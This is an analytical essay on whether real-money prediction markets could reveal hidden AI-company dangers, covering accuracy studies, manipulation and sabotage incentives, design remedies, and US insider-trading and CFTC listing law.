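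Real-money prediction markets had mixed results in the 2024 US election. Crane and Strumpf (2026) found in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* that Kalshi's prices beat every poll-based forecast in the presidential race. But Kalshi did worse than FiveThirtyEight's polling model on 24 contracts for seats in the House of Representatives, scoring 0.241 against 0.192 (lower is better). Those contracts drew less than $250,000 in total. Too little money may explain the result, but Kalshi had also opened the contracts only six days before the vote.

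PredictIt, an exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, scored worse in the presidential race (0.219) than the markets without such a limit (0.166 to 0.185). Crane and Strumpf argue that the limit stops well-informed traders from betting enough to set the price. If they are right, an exchange that wants insiders' information should be wary of capping their bets, even if a cap would make their betting look fairer.

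Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang reached a different ranking after studying more than 2,500 markets on the same election. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* reports their finding that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Hall adds that they found markets with more trading were no more accurate after accounting for the type of event. A Kalshi spokesman told DL News that the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets". The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Crane and Strumpf scored forecasts of the same races over the same days, while Clinton and Huang counted successes across many kinds of question.

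*Minimum Viable Liquidity*, an essay by a former Kalshi market maker, suggests why more money often makes little difference to accuracy. The author analysed 149 Kalshi events on US inflation, whose trading ranged from 7 contracts to more than 11 million. Volume explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. During a long quiet period, perhaps five or ten skilled traders kept the forecasts accurate for a few thousand dollars a month. These traders had built their models earlier, when casual traders' losses made it worthwhile.

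The essay proposes that a market needs only enough liquidity to attract someone who knows the answer:

liquidity needed = what that person must earn / gap between the price and the truth

By this rule, the engineer who needs $50,000 and sees a gap of 18 cents requires about $280,000 of liquidity. Beyond that point, extra money only raises her profit. The author concludes that a sponsor might need to pay only at the start. That makes sense for inflation, which the government publishes every month and which traders get better at forecasting with practice, but less sense for a break-in that happens once and that outsiders can't study. For a break-in, the sponsor would have to keep the money available for as long as it wanted a warning.

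More liquidity can even slow a price's response to new information. *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (Tetlock, 2008) found that it did not make prices more accurate on TradeSports, an early exchange, and sometimes made them less accurate. Tetlock suggests that people who post standing offers underestimate what other traders know, and so keep selling to them at old prices. The traders who kept selling to Van Dyke may have made the same mistake.

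Subsidies can have the same effect when an insider has little money. With *b* at $10,000, an engineer who spends $2,029 moves the price from 2 cents to 20 and expects to gain $2,982. With *b* at $168,000, the same $2,029 buys nearly 80,000 contracts and raises her expected gain to about $13,900, but moves the price only to 3.2 cents.

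## Distorting the price and causing the event

The money that attracts honest insiders can also attract manipulators. A price manipulator trades to mislead others, usually losing money in the market in the hope of gaining more elsewhere. An outcome manipulator changes the event to win the bet and profits from the market, so a bigger subsidy strengthens the incentive to interfere.

### Planted trades in laboratories and elections

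Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested price manipulation in a laboratory experiment published in 2006. Their subjects traded an asset that could be worth one of three amounts. The experimenters ruled out one wrong amount for half the traders and the other wrong amount for the rest, so no trader knew the value but the group had enough information to work it out. In some sessions the experimenters also paid certain traders more when the price was high. Those traders bid higher, but prices stayed about as accurate as without the payments, because the other traders became choosier about the offers they accepted.

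A later experiment, reported in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008), added observers who saw only the prices and had to forecast the asset's value, much as the public would with a contract on AI. Some traders had a reason to mislead the observers and tried to, but this did not make the observers' forecasts less accurate.

*Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) provides evidence from outside the laboratory by examining two attacks on TradeSports' contract on George W. Bush's re-election. On 15 October 2004, one trader's sales cut the price from 54 to 10 in three minutes, but within five minutes of the start the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. An attack a month earlier cut the price by 13 points, and its effect lasted about 45 minutes.

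The October trader would have lost more than a tenth of the money by buying the shares back immediately. But the attack took only about $20,000 and got into the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000, so someone who wanted publicity may have thought it worth the money.

Rhode and Strumpf also studied the election betting that flourished in New York from 1880 to 1944. Party officials bet openly, newspapers printed the odds, and each side accused the other of rigging them. In 1916 people bet the equivalent of $158 million in year-2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Prices moved after suspected manipulation but returned to near their old level within days. In 2000 Rhode and Strumpf placed random bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, about 2% of all trading, and prices typically recovered within a few hours.

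In all of these markets, many people could recognise a wrong price. Bettors on a presidential election have polls or at least newspapers, and the laboratory traders had clues they were free to use. Bettors on a concealed break-in would have no such public information, and they would have no private clues either if employers stopped their staff from betting.

### Small pushes that lasted

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested many smaller markets and got a less comforting result. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. They bought "Yes" in one group until the price rose by 5 points, bought "No" in another until it fell by 5, and left the third group alone. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the 10-point gap between the "Yes" and "No" groups would have disappeared.

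| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups | Share of the gap that other traders had undone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

No push could cost more than 200 mana, about $2 at the time. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, moving each price by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. Other traders seemed to undo these pushes faster, but a gap remained on each of the six days with full data.

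Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence with a model in which traders have limited money and may treat the price as evidence. A trader who sees a contract move from 30 to 35 cents may decide that somebody knows something, and raise her own estimate instead of selling. If every trader fully adopted the market price as her own estimate, nobody would correct it. The model also suggests that the TradeSports attacks faded so quickly because traders are more likely to see a 44-point crash with no news as a mistake than a 5-point move, which they may take as information.

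Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. Other traders reversed 33% of the manipulated price change within a week in markets with an above-average number of traders, and 17% in the rest. They reversed 47% where Metaculus had the same question and 23% where it didn't, though that difference could be chance. A contract on one AI company's security would probably have few traders and no outside forecast to check the price against.

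Even election markets can depend on a few people. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* reports that the top 1% of wallets account for 68% of Polymarket's trading on congressional races, and that ten wallets had bet on 426 of the 470 seats.

### Who corrects a false price

The usual defence of prediction markets is that a manipulator has to trade at bad prices, so other people can profit by trading against them. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds such a trader to a version of Kyle's model. If the other traders know which way the manipulator leans on average, they allow for it, and the lean has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading works like Kyle's random trading and helps informed traders hide their orders. In the earlier example of the $50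 share, a manipulator who doubled the random trading would double the insider's average profit, from $5,000 to $10,000. More people would then have reason to do research, which could make the price more accurate.

Traders can correct a distorted price only if someone who knows the truth is free to trade. If a company is hiding a theft of its model weights, the people who know are its staff. If they can't bet, the company can sell the contract to outsiders who know less than it does.

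Letting insiders bet helps, but the company has far more money. In a logarithmic market maker with *b* at $10,000, the engineer who believes that an event has a 20% chance pays $2,029 to move its price from 2 cents to 20. Her employer can push the price back to 2 cents by spending $23,026 on "No" contracts. If she is right about the odds, the company expects to lose $2,982, the same amount she expects to make. With *b* at $168,000, the company's expected loss is about $50,000. If a company is worth $1.5 trillion, as traders expected Anthropic to be, a 1% fall in its value is $15 billion. A company that size could pay to push the price down repeatedly if it feared that a rise would hurt its shares.

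The engineer could keep buying from the company at 2 cents, and in principle others should join her to profit from its losses. But outsiders would see only a price that jumped and fell back, which could also happen if she were gambling without inside information. On a public ledger, they might notice a wallet that kept buying "No", but they wouldn't know whose it was.

If traders know about the company's motive, they can partly allow for it. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues find that a price can still reveal what a trader with an outside motive knows if that trader makes a costly move to earn the others' trust. For example, a company with nothing to hide could buy more "No" contracts than a company hiding a theft would be willing to. In other outcomes of their model, the trader moves the price to the same level whatever it knows, so the price doesn't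 reveal the trader's information.

False alarms are even cheaper. A rival, or an investor betting that the company's shares will fall, could move the price from 2 cents to 20 for the same $2,029. If the true chance is 2%, this costs $1,528 on average. A trader who knows that the alarm is false could push the price back, but would have to tie up $23,026 until settlement. If settlement is two years away and she can earn 5% a year elsewhere, she would stop at about 11 cents, leaving about half of the price increase in place.

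In laboratory experiments, Deck, Lin and Porter (2013), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded traders whose only aim was manipulation could ruin the market's prices and mislead people who relied on them. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a simulation study, adds that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets that strictly limit each trader's position. That evidence is a poor basis for expecting accurate prices in a market where a company could stake millions.

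A company may be able to discredit a price without trading. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022), in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, found that people acting as managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were present, and that suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when no manipulation occurred. A company whose contract jumped to 20 cents could blame a hostile short seller, and the public could not easily check.

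The evidence on price manipulation from large election markets is reassuring, but contracts on hidden AI dangers would be more like the small Manifold markets. A manipulator could easily move their prices by a few points, which is a problem because an honest insider with modest savings may not move them any further.

### People who bet on what they control

The known cases of outcome manipulation are mostly petty. In July 2026 the CFTC settled a case against George Santos, a former congressman. It found that he had traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend that year's State of the Union address, an outcome he controlled, while posting misleading messages about his plans in order to move the price in his favour. The CFTC required him to give up $17,569.98 and pay a $17,500 penalty, and banned him from trading for three years.

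In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, Macey and Enriques list similar examples. The head of a large cryptocurrency exchange ended an earnings call by reading out the words that people had bet he would say. In November 2025, prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers with rigging individual pitches so that others could win bets on those pitches. Spectators could not easily tell a deliberately bad pitch from an ordinary one.

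Traders can also influence events that seem beyond any one person's control. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that people who held Polymarket's five-minute contracts on the price of Bitcoin traded Bitcoin itself just before settlement to push its price in their favor. The study covered about 16,000 contracts over two months and estimated that this manipulation cost ordinary traders about $1.28 million (Heid, 2026, *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*). Polymarket then began settling on an average price over time, which sharply reduced the manipulation.

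Macey and Enriques call contracts like these "corruption-prone", meaning that their payoff depends on something a participant can materially influence, either personally or through others. They think the Santos bet mainly hurt people who were trading for fun, but they are more critical of what they call sabotage payoffs, such as contracts on whether a website will go down or a power grid will fail, since an employee or even an outsider could cause the event. A contract on an AI security incident belongs in that group.

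### Staff who push in opposite directions

An employee doesn't have to commit a crime to influence an outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled staff who bet on whether a project would finish on time and could also make that more or less likely. The model measures probability in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). For each trader,

log-odds of success = log-odds of initial opinion + evidence + everyone's pushes

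A push can be positive or negative, and pushing harder takes progressively more effort. People push in the direction of their bets, so optimists work late while pessimists deliberately work slowly. Some of this effort cancels out and is wasted.

The opposing pushes don't cancel out completely. If the two traders are equally cautious, the net push favours the outcome with the lower market price, because the same push changes a probability near 50% more than it changes one near zero. A push of 0.5 raises a 20% chance to 29%, but the opposite push lowers a 5% chance only to 3%. The trader who thinks the unlikely outcome has a fair chance therefore gains more from pushing.

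If we replace the late project with an AI incident priced at 8 cents, the model implies that betting would make the incident more likely. The comparison is imperfect because the model assumes that pushing the outcome either way is equally burdensome. At an AI company, preventing incidents is part of the job, and causing one could mean prison. But neglect takes no effort and is hard to prove, so an employee who holds "Yes" contracts may be tempted to do less to prevent one.

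In this model, the price remains an accurate probability even after the manipulation. A market could have an excellent forecasting record while making the events it forecasts more common, and a study of accuracy alone would miss that harm. Chakraborty and Das reach a more pessimistic conclusion about prices in *Trading On A Rigged Game*. In their model, prices stay informative when some of the people who decide the outcome are unlikely to trade, but become nearly useless when all of them probably will.

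Real markets among staff have worked better than this might suggest. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, where traders could have had ulterior motives. The markets still beat the companies' expert forecasters, reducing the average squared error by up to a quarter. This is good evidence that employees can bet on their own company's affairs without ruining the forecasts, but weaker evidence about whether betting encourages sabotage, because the prizes were small and few of the questions concerned anything dangerous.

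### The Policy Analysis Market

The fear that bets might cause a disaster has already ended one government project, the Policy Analysis Market. It grew out of Hanson's ideas and had funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It would have let people trade on the economic, civil and military prospects of eight countries in and around the Middle East. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the Pentagon expected to enrol 10,000 traders by October 2003 and to spend $8 million setting it up.

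In late July 2003 several senators attacked the plan. One example shown to Congress was a bet on a biological weapons attack on Israel. Tom Daschle, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, said that the market "could provide an incentive to actually commit acts of terrorism". The economist Joseph Stiglitz raised the same objection and also warned that a market with few participants could be manipulated to give "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm". The Pentagon cancelled the project within days. CNN Money (2003) reports that John Poindexter, the retired admiral who oversaw it, also lost his job over the affair.

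Rasooly and Rozzi point out that the market would not have let people bet on the place or time of terrorist attacks, so the critics were partly attacking something its designers hadn't proposed. Macey and Enriques think some of the contracts deserved the criticism. They would have banned the one on a biological attack and allowed one on regime change in Iran. Because the market never ran, the episode is evidence only about the politics of such markets. An exchange that offered a contract on deaths from an AI-assisted attack might also have to withdraw it after a day of bad headlines.

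The extreme version of the fear that bettors will cause the event is an assassination market, where people bet on the date of a named person's death. Whoever plans the killing knows the date, bets on it cheaply and collects afterwards. Those who want the person dead can pay for the murder without hiring anyone, by betting on other dates and expecting to lose their money to the killer.

The sponsor of an AI safety market could create a similar bounty by accident. With *b* at $10,000, the sponsor could lose $39,120. That money is meant for an engineer who knows of a theft, but a hacker could also claim it by betting on a theft and then committing it. A foreign government stealing a model worth billions wouldn't care about $39,120. The bounty matters more for events that nobody would otherwise profit from, such as an embarrassing malfunction.

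### What sabotage would pay

Suppose an employee decides to cause the event. She buys "Yes" from 2 cents up to 50, which gets her about 38,900 contracts for $6,729. When the event happens they pay $38,918, a gain of about $32,200. In general, someone who moves the price from *r* to *p* and turns out to be right gains

b × ln(p/r)

She could make about $6,900 more by buying until the price was close to $1, but that would be more conspicuous. An engineer who had only learned that the event was certain would earn exactly as much, because the program pays traders for being right and can't detect why they were right.

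Most honest insiders are less certain. The engineer's expected gain of $2,982 is less than a tenth of the saboteur's. Raising *b* to make up for her risk of dismissal would raise both rewards by the same proportion.

| *b* | Honest engineer's expected gain | Saboteur's gain | Saboteur's stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | $2,982 | $32,200 | $6,700 |
| $168,000 | $50,000 | $541,000 | $113,000 |
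| $671,000 | $200,000 | $2.2 million | $452,000 |

A saboteur risks prison, and most people would not cause a disaster for any of these sums. But an AI company has thousands of employees and contractors, and only one of them has to be willing. With *b* at $168,000, someone who would pay $5 million to stay out of prison would gain on average from sabotage if the chance of being caught were below about 11%.

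An insider can also profit, more subtly, by doing nothing. Suppose the engineer finds a fault, and the chance of an incident is 20% if nobody repairs it and 2% if somebody does. With *b* at $10,000, she buys 25,055 contracts and the price rises to 20 cents, which is a useful warning. But if she then reports the fault, each contract loses 18 cents of expected value, which costs her about $4,510. She could sell the contracts first, but if nobody else had traded, the program would only give her money back, and the price would return to 2 cents.

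Deadlines give some traders a reason to delay disclosure. Suppose a contract pays if a company confirms a security failure by 31 December. A manager who holds "No" can win by letting the review run into January. An employee who holds "Yes" has the opposite incentive and might tip off a reporter in December. Encouraging such tips could be the market's most useful effect.

### Ways to make sabotage less profitable

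The simplest remedy is not to list the contract. Macey and Enriques would make this the default for contracts on decisions or statements controlled by one person, and on grave harms where forecasts have little value. They compare the rule to one in life insurance, where English law has refused since 1774 to recognise a policy on a stranger's life because the holder would gain from the death. They argue that prediction markets lose little by not listing such contracts, which is true of contracts on the next baseball pitch.

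The loss would be much greater for AI dangers. One careless engineer could make the stolen-weights contract pay out, and a few executives decide whether to confirm the theft. The safest contracts cover outcomes too broad for anyone to influence, such as total damage from cyberattacks in a year, but an engineer's secret would hardly change their value. Macey and Enriques would allow exceptions with safeguards such as independent verification, position limits or a ban on certain participants. But banning the company's staff would exclude the people whose knowledge the market is meant to reveal.

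An exchange could instead list contracts on past events. Macey and Enriques distinguish an employee who knows a finished result from a person who can still change it. A contract could cover whether anyone had stolen a leading company's weights before trading opened, and settle on whatever became public over the next three years. Nobody could win by causing a theft, although traders could still influence whether one came to light. Such contracts would suit break-ins and past test results better than future dangers, because they would reveal nothing about a model likely to fail next month.

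Other remedies change what staff can buy or when they get paid. The table shows each one applied to the market with *b* at $10,000 and an opening price of 2 cents. The honest engineer again believes the chance is 20%.

| Rule | Saboteur's gain | Honest engineer's expected gain | Price after the honest bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | $32,200 | $2,980 | 20 cents |
| Stake of at most $850 | $16,100 | $2,540 | 10 cents |
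| At most 5,000 contracts | $4,900 | $870 | 3 cents |
| Payment three years late | $26,900 | $2,320 | 17 cents |
| Staff may buy only "No" | None | None | 2 cents |

At these prices, PredictIt's old limit of $850 would buy nearly 17,000 contracts. Even so, it would halve the saboteur's gain and reduce the honest engineer's by only 15%, which is worthwhile if outsiders would notice a rise to 10 cents. A limit on the number of contracts cuts the saboteur's gain much further but leaves almost no warning from any one person. If five engineers knew of the danger and each bought 5,000 contracts, the price would again reach 20 cents. Any limit requires the exchange to know who its customers are, since a saboteur could otherwise open ten accounts. Identity checks also make it easier for an employer to find the honest engineer.

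Delaying payouts gives investigators time to find out whether a winner caused the event. But the delay takes a larger share of an honest engineer's profit than of a saboteur's, because the saboteur's profit is much larger. At 5% interest, and ignoring the threat of prison, investigators would have to catch about four in five saboteurs before sabotage stopped being profitable on average. An honest winner would also face an inquiry into how she knew.

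Letting staff bet only that safety will fail preserves the warning but also the full incentive for sabotage. It would stop managers from lowering the price through their personal accounts, but the company could still get someone else to do it. Letting staff bet only that safety will hold removes the saboteur's profit, but an engineer who knows of a danger can only stay out of the market, and outsiders would learn little from her absence. With the price at 2 cents, a bet on safety could win at most about $200, so even staff who were sure that all was well would seldom bother. The rule would be more useful when outsiders overestimated the risk. If the price were 30 cents and the true chance 2%, an insider could expect to make about $2,800 by correcting the price.

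A more promising version would give staff "No" contracts at the start and let them sell. Suppose an engineer holds 25,055 of them, worth about $24,600 when the chance of an incident is 2%. If she learns that the chance is 20%, she can sell them all to the program for $23,026, which moves the price of "Yes" to 20 cents. That is $2,982 more than the contracts would pay out on average if she kept them, so she gains by giving the warning. But she can't gain by causing an incident, because selling brings in less than she would expect to collect if everything stayed safe. Once she has sold, she also has no financial reason to leave the fault unfixed.

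But giving that many contracts to 200 people could cost a sponsor about $5 million if nothing went wrong. The sponsor would also have to guess beforehand which staff would learn of a danger and which dangers to cover. Someone who holds "No" contracts also has a reason to hide an incident until she has sold them. A saboteur could still bet through a friend, as anyone could under the other rules.

Employers could also help by promising not to punish staff for betting. If that let the sponsor keep *b* at $10,000, the saboteur's $32,200 would be small next to the $1 million in pay and shares she could lose. The $32,200 might look larger to a contractor with the same access but no shares.

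## What the law allows

An employer's promise not to punish betting would protect an engineer's job, and in the United States it could also determine whether her bet is a crime. The rule that regulators use against insiders on prediction markets forbids deceiving whoever entrusted the trader with the information, and an engineer doesn't deceive a company that has agreed to her bet.

### A duty to the source

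The CFTC regulates event contracts as derivatives, which the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) defines as financial contracts whose value comes from an underlying asset or variable. The agency relies on its Rule 180.1 against insider trading. *CFTC Trading Rule Can't Police Prediction Markets Yet* (De Silva, 2026) traces this 2011 rule to Rule 10b-5, the SEC's rule against fraud in share trading.

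According to Samuel and colleagues, the CFTC has to prove that a person intentionally traded on material non-public information, or passed it to someone else, in breach of a duty of trust and confidence owed to its source. Share trading has an additional theory, under which an executive who buys her own company's shares on inside information wrongs the shareholders who sell to her. Event contracts have no shareholders, so the security engineer doesn't wrong the stranger who sells her "Yes" by keeping quiet about the theft, though she does wrong her employer by using its secret.

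So a trader who owes nobody a duty may use what she knows. Derivatives markets have always allowed this. A farmer who sells wheat futures, for example, knows more about his own crop than the buyer does. The same freedom covers an AI company that sells the stolen-weights contract to keep its price down, because the company owns the secret and so misappropriates nothing. Unless the company also lied about the theft, the CFTC would have to show that it meant to create an artificial price, which is harder to prove. The law is therefore tougher on an engineer who buys the contract because she knows of a theft than on an employer who uses the same knowledge to sell it.

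On 25 February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory about two cases of insider trading and fraud on Kalshi (Dechert, *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, 2026). In one, an editor used his employer's secrets to bet on the YouTube channel he worked for. In the other, a political candidate bet on his own race. The employer's consent might have excused the editor, but it has no bearing on the candidate, because his plans were his own and the problem was that he could change the outcome.

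In March the CFTC's enforcement director, David Miller, said that liability for insider trading depends on a duty owed to the source of the information. In these remarks, his first public ones in the job, he also rejected the idea that insider-trading law doesn't apply to prediction markets (Chepkova (2026), *CFTC Says Prediction Markets Are Derivatives, Not Gambling*). About two weeks later the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, promised a congressional committee that anyone who engaged in insider trading would "face the full force of the law" (Selig (2026)).

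### What the two prosecutions rest on

Prosecutors have charged both Van Dyke, the soldier who allegedly bet on the Maduro raid, and Spagnuolo, the Google engineer, with commodities fraud and wire fraud.

The case against Spagnuolo is an ordinary misappropriation case. The US Attorney says in the Justice Department's announcement that he "violated the duties he owed to his employer". The wire fraud charge treats Google's confidential data as property that Spagnuolo obtained by deception. The Supreme Court accepted that idea in 1987, in the case of a Wall Street Journal reporter who tipped off traders about his forthcoming columns. Wire fraud doesn't require the contract to be a derivative, so the charge could survive even if a court found that the CFTC's rule didn't apply.

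Van Dyke owed his duty to the government. The CFTC sued him under Rule 180.1 and a 2010 law known as the Eddie Murphy rule, after the star of *Trading Places*, a film in which traders get hold of a secret crop report. The Eddie Murphy rule forbids federal employees to trade for personal gain on government information that the public doesn't have. A supervisor's permission would probably not help, because the law depends on whether the information is public. The rule matters for AI because government scientists also test unreleased models. Even if an AI company agreed to let them bet on the results, they could still be breaking the rule.

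The wire fraud charge against Van Dyke may be weaker than the one against Spagnuolo. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that a health agency's confidential plans for a new regulation were not the kind of property that the wire fraud law protects. Prosecutors can reply that plans for a military raid are different.

Spagnuolo moved to dismiss the charges in September 2026. No appeals court has yet considered two weak points in the commodities charge. The first is whether the contracts count as swaps. The CFTC's authority over most event contracts comes from the legal definition of a swap, which covers payments that depend on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A defendant could argue that which singer tops a list of searches has no such consequence. The second is whether the law applies to trading abroad. Spagnuolo lives in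 Switzerland, and Polymarket's international exchange isn't registered with the CFTC. The law covers foreign swap dealings only if they have a direct and significant connection with US commerce or are a way of evading the rules.

A ruling that search rankings have no commercial consequence would do little to protect an engineer who bets on a theft of model weights, since a theft worth billions clearly has commercial consequences. A ruling on geography would matter more because it might put foreign staff who bet on overseas exchanges outside the CFTC's jurisdiction, though wire fraud law and their employment contracts would still be obstacles.

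### If the employer agrees

The best authority on consent is a Supreme Court case about shares, *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was planning a takeover, and he bought shares in the target. The court upheld the misappropriation theory against him. Under that theory, the offence is pretending to be loyal to the source while secretly using its information. The court added that someone who tells the source he plans to trade hasn't deceived it, so there is no fraud, although he may still have breached a duty of loyalty under state law.

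Taken literally, this means that an engineer who emailed her managers that she was about to bet on the break-in would escape the misappropriation charge even if they objected. They could still fire and sue her, so few people would try it. If the company agrees to the bet, there is neither fraud nor a breach of loyalty. Because the CFTC copied Rule 180.1 from Rule 10b-5, courts will probably read it the same way, but none has yet had to decide whether an employer can permit bets on event contracts.

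The court added that someone who owes a duty to two parties has to tell both. O'Hagan owed duties to his firm and its client. Many people who know of AI dangers are in the same position. An outside tester owes confidentiality to both the testing organisation and the AI company whose model it examines, so both would have to agree. An engineer who learned of a theft from the FBI could not rely on her employer's permission, because the company has no right to license that information.

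A company can also shape the duty through its own policies, which Debevoise advises companies to review with event contracts in mind. In 2024 a jury found a biotechnology executive, Matthew Panuwat, liable for insider trading because he bought options on a competitor after learning that his own company was about to be acquired. The case against him relied partly on his employer's policy, which barred staff from using its secrets to trade in other listed companies. If a policy can extend the duty in this way, it should also be able to narrow it. OpenAI could, for example, exempt a published list of safety contracts from its ban on bets that use confidential information.

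Besides company policies, confidentiality agreements usually forbid employees to use the company's information as well as to disclose it, and they often continue after an employee leaves. Trade-secret law also covers unauthorised use. A bet uses information without stating it, so a careful licence to bet would have to amend the agreements too. The licence should also come from the board. Because a company acts through its managers, an executive could otherwise sign her own permission to bet on an announcement she controls, and she would then look much more like O'Hagan than like a licensed employee.

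### Which contracts an exchange may list

Even a licensed engineer can bet only if an exchange lists a contract. On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on which event contracts exchanges may list. According to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), the agency proposed a blanket ban on several categories in 2024, withdrew it in February 2026, and proposed a case-by-case test in June.

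CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes two steps. The CFTC first asks whether a contract involves an activity that Congress listed: terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or conduct that is unlawful under federal or state law. If it does, the CFTC decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. If it is, exchanges can't list it for trading. A contract involves a listed activity only if an event within that activity settles the contract. In an example from the CFTC's June proposal, a contract on a missile strike on a particular city involves war, but a contract on the price of oil doesn't, even if a war affects the price.

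At the second step, the CFTC weighs how useful the contract's price would be, including for managing risk, against the dangers of manipulation, unclear settlement, misuse of confidential information and strain on the exchange's compliance staff. But EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the agency expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war.

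The review runs to a fixed timetable:

| Deadline | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 10 days after listing | The CFTC must have opened its review |
| Day 15 of the review | It sends the exchange its concerns in writing |
| Day 30 | The exchange can reply and propose changes or safeguards |
| Day 60 | CFTC officials can recommend a decision |
| Day 70 | The exchange can respond to the recommendation |
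| Day 90 | The Commission can issue a final order |

If the CFTC issues no order, the contract can stay on the exchange. The June proposal let the CFTC ask an exchange to suspend trading during the review, but did not make suspension automatic. A disputed contract on an AI danger could therefore trade for about 100 days before the CFTC removed it. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, in February 2027 at the earliest.

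### An attack, a breach and a delay

The June proposal's worked examples give a good idea of how contracts on AI dangers would fare.

| Contract | What settles it | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI-assisted cyberattack blacks out a city for a day | The attack | The CFTC reviews it and almost certainly rejects it |
| Someone steals a leading AI company's model weights | The theft | The CFTC reviews it and very probably rejects it |
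| A leading AI company confirms such a theft | The company's announcement | Probably escapes the public-interest test, but is easy to manipulate |
| A company releases its next model late | The company's decision | Escapes the public-interest test |

The attack contract closely resembles one of the CFTC's own examples of terrorism, a politically motivated cyberattack that shuts down electricity transmission for more than 24 hours. Vague wording would not avoid this, because the proposal treats any contract that could pay out because of terrorism, war or assassination as involving that activity unless its terms rule those causes out. A contract on any AI-related blackout would therefore have to exclude deliberate political attacks, which are a large part of what people worry about.

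Contracts on broad totals are more likely to be allowed. Under the proposal, contracts on crime rates over a wide area and a long period are acceptable because they don't reward anyone for a particular crime. A contract on a year's total damage from cyberattacks might be acceptable for the same reason, but it would reveal little of what any one engineer knows.

Stealing model weights is a crime, so a contract on the theft itself would involve unlawful activity, but a contract on whether the company confirms the theft might not. The proposal's example is a contract on whether someone will be convicted of securities fraud, which passes the first step because it is settled by a court's judgment, a lawful act. A company's announcement is also lawful, but a company is less independent than a court, and the CFTC could decide that a contract on "the company admits the theft" is effectively a contract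 on the theft. A contract on a regulator's safety notice would be more likely to pass, since under the proposal new airport screening measures don't involve terrorism even if fear of terrorism prompted them.

An exchange still has other duties after a contract passes the first step. The law has long required exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, and Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets* reports that in March the CFTC reminded them that they are the front-line regulators on this point. The stolen-weights contract might fail this requirement instead, because a handful of executives decide whether and when to confirm a theft.

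A contract on a delayed release raises the fewest legal problems, and exchanges already list similar contracts, but it would also reveal the least about a hidden danger.

### How insiders count in the test

The CFTC proposal treats insiders mainly as a risk. It disfavours a contract if only a few people have real insight into the event, especially if the law bars them from trading. Outsiders would then have no basis for a view, and the price would contain little information. The proposal looks more favourably on a contract if the exchange bars likely insiders and checks customers' identities.

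These two considerations conflict when the danger is concealed. An exchange that bars AI staff satisfies the CFTC's wish for safeguards, but leaves people who know nothing about the danger to set the price. Letting staff trade would improve the price but weaken the exchange's case that it has safeguards. The employer's consent could ease this conflict. With it, the law no longer bars the staff from trading, and their bets do not misuse confidential information. The exchange could then fairly argue that its contract would yield real information without encouraging anyone to break a duty.

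It would still face the agency's main objection. According to the proposal, people who know about a specific crime should tell the authorities confidentially, because trading on it in public could tip off the criminals and compromise an investigation. This is a strong argument against a contract on a planned attack. It is weaker against a contract on an alarming test result, which may not be evidence of a crime, or on a theft that the company has already decided not to report.

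The proposal also gives a reason to allow listing. A ban might push trading to foreign exchanges with less supervision, and the agency counts that likelihood in a contract's favour. Polymarket's international exchange makes such a shift realistic.

### Staff of listed companies

Employees of a listed company are also subject to securities law, as Anthropic's staff have been since the company went public in November 2026. If one of them sold shares because she knew of an unannounced theft, she would breach a duty to the company's shareholders, and her managers could not authorize the sale. Permission to bet on event contracts would not lift the ban on trading the shares.

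The event contract might fall under the SEC's jurisdiction. US law treats a swap as "security-based" if it depends on an event at a single issuer of securities and the event directly affects that issuer's finances. The CFTC accepts that its exclusive authority does not cover such swaps. A contract on a confirmed theft of Anthropic's best model could well qualify, while one on a two-week release delay probably would not. Private companies issue shares too, so the question existed before the flotation, but a quoted share price makes a financial effect much easier to show. Exchanges can offer security-based swaps to the general public only under far stricter conditions than ordinary event contracts, so a contract could pass the CFTC's test and still be unlawful to sell.

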